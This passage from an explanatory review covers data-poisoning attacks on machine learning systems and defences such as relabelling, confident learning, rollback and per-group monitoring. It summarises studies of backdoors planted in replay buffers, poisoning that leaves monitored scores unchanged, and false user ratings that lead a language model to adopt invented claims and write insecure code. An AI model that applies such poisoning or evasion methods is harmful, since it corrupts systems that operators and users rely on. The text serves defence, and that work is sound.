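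Relabelling was tested on tumour data, handwritten digits and spam, using a linear classifier and an attacker who knew the training data and the learning method. The attacker tried flipping each label in turn, retrained the classifier after each flip, and kept the flip that did the most harm. Flipping 20 per cent of the labels this way multiplied the error rate by 2.8 on tumours, 6.0 on digits and 4.5 on spam. After relabelling, the error rate was close to its original level on tumours and spam, and only slightly higher on digits.

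These are good results, but each training set had only 100 examples. The method also needed 100 trusted examples to choose the number of neighbours. More neighbours worked better against heavy poisoning, while fewer worked slightly better when there was little or no poisoning. On clean data, relabelling made the classifier slightly less accurate, probably because it changed some correct labels near the boundary between classes. An operator should therefore use relabelling after confirming an attack, not in every round.

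The method depends on the flips being scattered. If an attacker flips 20 per cent of the labels at random in a group of spam emails, a majority of nine neighbours will be wrong only about 2 per cent of the time, so relabelling would reduce the wrong labels from 20 to about 2 per cent. If the attacker instead flips 80 per cent of the labels on delivery scams, the majority will be wrong about 98 per cent of the time, and relabelling will change almost all the remaining correct labels to wrong ones. Paudice and colleagues leave attacks with coordinated flips to future work.

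### Confident learning

Another method, confident learning, uses the predicted probabilities from cross-validation, which the operator may already have. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, describe it in these steps:

1. Cross-validate and record the predicted probability of every class for each held-out example. Northcutt and colleagues used four folds.
2. For each class, average the predicted probability of that class over all the examples that carry its label. This average is the class's threshold.
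3. If an example's probability for another class reaches that class's threshold, count it as a likely error. If it reaches several thresholds, choose the class with the highest probability.
4. Count the likely errors for each pair of recorded and probable classes.
5. Remove the likely errors and retrain, giving more weight to classes that have lost examples.

Suppose emails labelled "spam" have an average spam probability of 0.90, and emails labelled "not spam" have an average "not spam" probability of 0.80. These averages are the thresholds for the two classes. An email labelled "not spam" with a spam probability of 0.93 counts as a likely error. One with a spam probability of 0.85 reaches neither threshold, so the method doesn't flag it. Separate thresholds help when a model is more confident about one class than another.

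The last step corrects the class mix. If a batch contains 3,000 spam emails and cleaning removes 600 that were labeled "not spam", each of the remaining 2,400 gets a weight of 3,000 ÷ 2,400, or 1.25.

The counts from the fourth step also help the operator find the cause of an alarm. Suppose earlier batches had about 20 likely errors in each direction, but a new batch has 600 spam messages likely mislabeled as "not spam" and only 20 likely errors the other way. The operator then knows which labels to review first. Northcutt and colleagues used such counts to estimate that 645 images of missiles in ImageNet, a large photo collection, carried the broader label "projectile". Honest errors can also be one-sided, so it is important to compare the counts with those from earlier batches.

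Northcutt and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the method finds exactly the wrong labels. One is that the chance of a wrong label depends only on an example's true class. Random flips from spam to "not spam" meet this condition, but an attack on delivery scams alone does not. The predicted probabilities must also be good enough. If the model learns the attacker's rule, it gives delivery scams a high "not spam" probability, so their flipped labels look correct. Using probabilities from the old model, or from cross-validation on the whole pool, reduces this risk.

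Even without an attack, confident learning and human reviewers can disagree. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found that the label errors confident learning identified in CIFAR-10 did not match well with those that people recognised. Using the method to decide which labels people should check first is therefore safer than deleting everything it flags.

Automatic cleaning also makes the cross-validation score useless for judging the repair, because removing examples where the model's prediction differs from the label will raise the score of any batch, even one with perfect labels. The removed examples may also be the most useful for training. When Subasri and colleagues updated their hospital model, training on all patients worked better than training only on those whose outcomes the model had predicted correctly. The operator should judge the repair by the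 trusted score and by a fresh sample of checked labels.

### Rollback and retraining

Correcting the labels doesn't repair a model that has already learned from them. An operator who retrains from scratch on the whole pool can simply train again on the corrected pool. One who continues training the same model each round has more to do:

1. Find the earliest round with flipped labels.
2. Restore the model saved before that round, along with any other data that the updates use.
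3. Remove or correct the flipped labels in every later batch and in the replay buffer.
4. Repeat the later updates in order.
5. Score the repaired model on trusted examples, class by class, and compare it with the model in service.

In the second step, restoring only the model may not be enough, because regularised methods also store information about which parameters matter for earlier data, and a poisoned batch can distort that information. Hu and Duan's algorithm therefore restores it too.

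The earliest poisoned round may be well before the alarm. If the attack continued without a break once it started, the operator can find its beginning by repeatedly halving the range of weeks to search. With a year of weekly batches, reviewers first check a sample from week 26. If its labels are normal, the attack began later, and they check week 39 next. About six checks of 132 labels each are enough, or roughly 800 labels, compared with almost 7,000 for sampling every batch. Each check can be wrong, so reviewers should also check larger samples from the weeks on either side of the apparent start. If the attacker stopped and started again, reviewers will have to check more batches.

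Sometimes it is better to discard the whole batch. If the batch is a tenth of the pool and contains nothing new, the model will lose little. If a malware detector's batch contains the only examples of a new family, paying experts to relabel those examples is probably worthwhile. If the repaired model does no better than the one in service, the operator can keep the old model running until the next batch arrives.

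## Poisoning that leaves the monitored scores unchanged

Some poisoning attacks do not change the monitored scores. The damage may affect only examples that are rare in the test data or missing from it, or it may appear only after a later update. To find it, the operator has to measure something other than those scores.

### Poison in the replay buffer

*Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (Ariffin, Haris and colleagues, 2026) tests two attacks on a neural network that detects intrusions. The model learned eight classes of network traffic, one harmless and seven malicious, in four rounds of two classes each. After every round, the system added a share of each class's training examples to its replay buffer. Both attacks altered only this buffer.

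The label-flipping attack gave every example stored in the buffer a wrong label. Accuracy on a test of all eight classes fell from 0.9995 to 0.0053, a drop that any monitor of overall accuracy would detect. The study lists this result under a poison rate of 1 per cent, but that figure is the size of the buffer, which held 1 per cent of each class's training examples. The result is therefore a poor guide to the effect of flipping 1 per cent of the stored labels.

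Even this attack could have escaped a monitor that scored only the newest data. The two classes from the last round make up 0.52 per cent of the test examples, almost exactly the network's accuracy after the attack, so it had probably learned those two classes well and got nearly everything else wrong. Its macro-F1 was 0.21, which is too high for a network that put almost everything in one class, as Ariffin and colleagues conclude this one did. F1 combines the share of a class's examples that a model finds with the share of its detections that are right, and macro-F1 averages this over all classes equally. The same network without a replay buffer did put almost everything in the newest classes, and its macro-F1 was 0.0014.

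The other attack planted a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes a model give the attacker's chosen answer whenever an input contains it. Here the pattern made the model classify malicious traffic as harmless.

| Share of training examples in the buffer | Accuracy with the backdoor | Macro-F1 with the backdoor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.9992 | 0.9679 |
| 5% | 0.9982 | 0.9047 |
| 10% | 0.9776 | 0.8933 |
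| No attack | 0.9995 | 0.9957 |

In six of nine measurements, an estimated 95 to 100 per cent of the malicious traffic with the pattern got through. The other three estimates were impossible, at between 150 and 220 per cent. Ariffin and colleagues calculated the rates by dividing the poisoned model's extra mistakes by the number of test examples to which they had just added the pattern. This method is unreliable when that number is small (20 in one case) or when the test data still contain the pattern from an earlier round. The backdoor clearly worked, but the exact rates are uncertain.

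The 2.2-point fall with the largest buffer probably came from test examples to which the researchers had added the pattern. With the smallest buffer, they added it to about 1 per cent of the target class's test examples. If they used 10 per cent with the largest buffer, about 4,900 test examples contained the pattern, or 2.2 per cent of the total. A fall of 2.2 points would set off most alarms, but an operator's trusted set wouldn't contain the pattern, so its score would probably fall much less.

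Macro-F1 moved more than accuracy but would be an unreliable alarm here. One class, Heartbleed, has only two test examples but counts for an eighth of the average. Misclassifying one example from another class as Heartbleed lowers macro-F1 by 0.025. Even unpoisoned detectors with 1 and 5 per cent buffers had macro-F1 scores of only 0.94 and 0.93.

An operator who doesn't know the pattern can't test for it directly, but can check the buffer for tampering. When an example enters the buffer, the operator can calculate a checksum, a short code that changes if anyone alters the example's features or label. Keeping the checksums on a separate system and verifying them before each round would have exposed both attacks. It would not expose examples that were poisoned before they entered the buffer, so Ariffin and colleagues' advice to recheck stored labels and features regularly still applies.

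### Damage to a small group

If a group makes up a share *g* of all cases and accuracy on it falls by *d* points, overall accuracy falls by *g* × *d*. For a group that makes up 0.5 per cent of cases, that is at most 0.5 points. In Ariffin and colleagues' data, attempts to guess passwords for remote logins make up 0.52 per cent of the test examples, so a detector could miss every one and still score above 99 per cent.

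Suppose fake invoices make up 0.5 per cent of email, and a spam filter normally catches 95 per cent of them. If an attacker makes it miss them all, overall accuracy falls by 0.475 points. The 1.13-point threshold for separate sets of 2,000 trusted emails would detect this drop about 17 per cent of the time. Scoring the filters from before and after the attack on the same emails, with the 0.52-point threshold, would raise that to about 44 per cent.

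But each set contains about ten fake invoices, which is plenty if the operator scores them separately. The table gives the smallest number needed to detect the damage at least 90 per cent of the time, with a false alarm rate of at most 1 per cent.

| Accuracy on fake invoices after the attack | Fall in overall accuracy (points) | Fake invoices needed | Mistakes that raise an alarm | Random emails that contain this many, on average |
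| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0.48 | 2 | 2 | 400 |
| 50% | 0.23 | 9 | 3 | 1,800 |
| 75% | 0.10 | 35 | 6 | 7,000 |
| 90% | 0.03 | about 350 | 28 | about 70,000 |

Checking a few examples from each group takes far fewer verified examples than enlarging a random sample. Suppose the operator sorts email into 200 groups, verifies three examples from each, and raises an alarm if the filter gets all three wrong. If the filter is 95 per cent accurate, an undamaged group causes a false alarm once in 8,000 rounds, and all 200 together cause one in about 2.5 per cent of rounds. These 600 verified emails are enough to reveal complete failure on any of the groups, but they may not reveal an attack on something narrower, such as the invoices of one company.

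An attacker can target individual examples. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, studied malware detectors trained on labels from antivirus products. The attack used slightly altered copies of chosen programs, and the antivirus products mislabelled these copies. The researchers targeted 30 malicious and 30 harmless programs, added 100 mislabelled samples per target to the training data, and retrained eight kinds of detector from scratch. The samples for one target made up 0.06 per cent of the training data, and those for all 60 made up 3.7 per cent.

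With labels from 13 antivirus products combined, the detectors misclassified 92 per cent of the original targets on average. Their average F1 hardly changed, from 97.43 per cent without poisoning to between 97.28 and 97.37 per cent across the poisoned versions. The 60 targets came from a test set of about 48,000 programs, so misclassifying every target would lower accuracy by only about 0.12 percentage points.

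These results assume that developers collect the altered programs. The evidence that the attack would work outside the laboratory is stronger for harmless programs than for malware. On VirusTotal, altering the harmless programs raised the average number of antivirus products that flagged them from 0 to 26, enough for many developers to label them malicious. Altering the malware lowered the average from 52 to 29, so most developers would still have labelled it correctly.

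Yang and colleagues tried six existing defences, and the best lowered the share of misclassified targets only from 92 to 82 per cent. Most such defences look for examples with unusual features, but these programs looked normal. The many near-copies of each target in the training data are a better clue. Yang and colleagues recommend finding groups of very similar files and limiting their number or weight in training.

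Cross-validation might also reveal this attack if the operator treats near-copies of a program like exact copies and keeps them in the same fold. With 3.7 per cent of the labels wrong, the score should then fall by about 3.5 points. Nobody appears to have tried this on the antivirus attack.

It also helps to keep a list of examples that the model must always classify correctly. In one test, Yang and colleagues targeted the notorious WannaCry ransomware and the main scanning program of an antivirus product. Both are obvious candidates for such a list, and a mistake on either would be reason enough to hold back the new model.

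### Damage to earlier tasks

A continual learner may need to keep performing tasks that no longer appear in its training data. If the operator tests only the newest task, an attacker can damage performance on the older ones unnoticed.

*Data Poisoning Attack Aiming the Vulnerability of Continual Learning* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2022) tests an attack on a network trained on five versions of a handwritten-digit task, each with the pixels scrambled differently. The training method stored no old examples but limited changes to the parameters that mattered most for earlier tasks. The attacker tried to make the network forget the first task by altering the images in the fifth while leaving their labels correct.

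In Liu and Ditzler's label-flipping attack, mislabelled digits from the first task made up 1 per cent of the training data for the last two tasks. The network they attacked used generative replay, in which a second network produces imitations of old examples to mix into later training data.

| Accuracy (%) | Altered images, before | Altered images, after | 1% flipped labels, before | 1% flipped labels, after |
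| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First task | 90.29 | 60.05 | 93.25 | 49.59 |
| Newest task | 97.00 | 96.20 | 94.51 | 94.74 |
| Average of all five tasks | 94.83 | 87.99 | 95.25 | 85.28 |

In both experiments, the score on the newest task is not a useful warning of the attack. Han and colleagues also added random noise to the images, which lowered accuracy on the newest task about as much as the attack did. But with noise the network still scored 86.57 per cent on the first task, so the attack caused the severe forgetting.

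The effect of flipped labels varied a lot between datasets and methods. On small photographs, flipping 1 per cent of the labels lowered first-task accuracy only from 78.3 to 76.9 per cent. On rotated digits, with the parameter-protecting method that Han and colleagues used, flipping 1 per cent lowered accuracy from 63.2 to 60.8 per cent, and flipping 5 per cent lowered it to 33.0 per cent.

A test that covers every task would have exposed the damage in the table, since the average fell by 7 points in one experiment and 10 in the other. An operator who can't keep the old training data, for privacy or storage reasons, may still be able to keep a few dozen verified examples of each task. Thirty-five are usually enough to notice a fall from 95 to 75 per cent, according to the calculation for fake invoices.

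Without any old examples, the operator can only inspect the new data. Liu and Ditzler tested filters that discard the most unusual 5 per cent of it. The best filter removed 98 per cent of the flipped examples from a set of digits, but only 59 per cent from the photographs. They also designed poisoned images with correct labels. These images did less harm but were harder to find, and no filter removed more than 18 per cent of them from the digits.

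### Damage that appears after a later update

A model can also pass every test and then fail after learning from a clean batch. In *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021) simulated an attack that gradually makes a model vulnerable to one particular later update. In their federated-learning experiment, 1,000 poisoned updates lowered accuracy on small photographs only from 83.38 to 82.09 per cent. A single update on an unpoisoned batch then cut accuracy to 27.66 per cent.

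The attack was weaker when the attacker could alter only the training images instead of the updates. The largest fall in accuracy from one update was about 12 points, and accuracy had already slipped to between 78 and 82 per cent before it. The attacker also needed to follow the model's state throughout training. Neither version flipped labels, so it is unclear how well label flipping could produce the same delayed effect.

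An operator who tests each new model before release would notice a fall to 28 per cent and keep the old model in service. The danger is greater in systems that put every small update straight into use. Even with testing, the cause would be hard to find. Reviewers would find nothing wrong with the last batch, and rolling back one round would restore a model that is still vulnerable.

An operator can investigate by training several older saved models on the same batch. If the batch ruins last week's model but not one from two months ago, the updates in between probably caused the vulnerability. The operator can then roll back to a model saved before it appeared.

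A fixed baseline may give some warning. With the CUSUM settings used earlier for slow poisoning, a lasting fall of 1.29 points would trigger an alarm in the second round, ignoring chance variation. A more patient attacker could keep the scores closer to the baseline.

Limiting the size of each update also helps. With a very strict limit, Pang and colleagues' model kept an accuracy of 81 per cent after the same attack. However, they found that limiting updates slows ordinary learning.

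### False feedback to language models

Some developers periodically retrain language models on users' ratings of the models' answers. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down serves as a label, so a user who approves a false answer is doing something close to label flipping. Unlike someone who only flips labels, this user also writes the prompt and can steer the model towards the answer they want to reward.

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) simulated this with a small open model, Zephyr-7B. In the main experiments, they trained it on 2,000 rated answers, 200 of them from the attacker. One aim was to make the model treat an invented animal as real. In multiple-choice questions, it chose the false claim 5 per cent of the time before the attack and 51 or 65 per cent afterwards, depending on the version of the attack. With invented financial news, the rate rose from 34 to 81 per cent.

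An ordinary evaluation did not reveal the attack. On TinyMMLU, a 100-question test of general knowledge, the model's score stayed at around 60 per cent after it learned about the animal, and rose by two points after it learned the false news. A test this short can't measure small changes well, but a longer one would probably have missed the attack too, because a false belief about one animal should not affect answers about history or physics.

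The effect was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. In most of these tests it reverted to its earlier knowledge. Even when half of 10,000 ratings were poisoned, only 16 per cent of its answers contained the false claim. Programming tasks were a worrying exception, because after the standard attack 60 per cent of the model's answers contained the security flaw that the attacker had rewarded.

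With another common training method, direct preference optimisation, the false claim appeared in only 11 per cent of multiple-choice answers and 5 per cent of open ones. These rates are far lower than the first method's, although Hillel and colleagues call the two methods' results comparable. They studied single updates of small models, not a long series of updates to a commercial one.

Adding honest feedback gave little protection. With 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false news 73 per cent of the time. Honest users were rating answers on other subjects, so their feedback did little to contradict the attacker. Poisoned preference data can have similar effects on models that handle images as well as text. *DPOison-VL* (2026) reports that attacks poisoning 2 per cent of the data had high success rates, while accuracy on clean inputs stayed high.

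A standard set of questions can't cover every subject an attacker might choose, but the operator can write new ones based on the feedback. If many ratings in a batch concern the same company, for example, reviewers can ask the old and new models about that company and check any answers that differ. They should use open questions as well as multiple choice, because the two formats can give very different results. For code, the operator can give both models the same programming tasks and run a security scanner on their answers. These checks seem promising, but Hillel and colleagues did not test them.

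The operator should repeat such checks after every update. *Layer of Truth* (2025) tracked language models during further training on false text and found that their answers often stayed the same for a long time before changing abruptly. A correct answer before an update is therefore weak evidence that the model will answer correctly after it.
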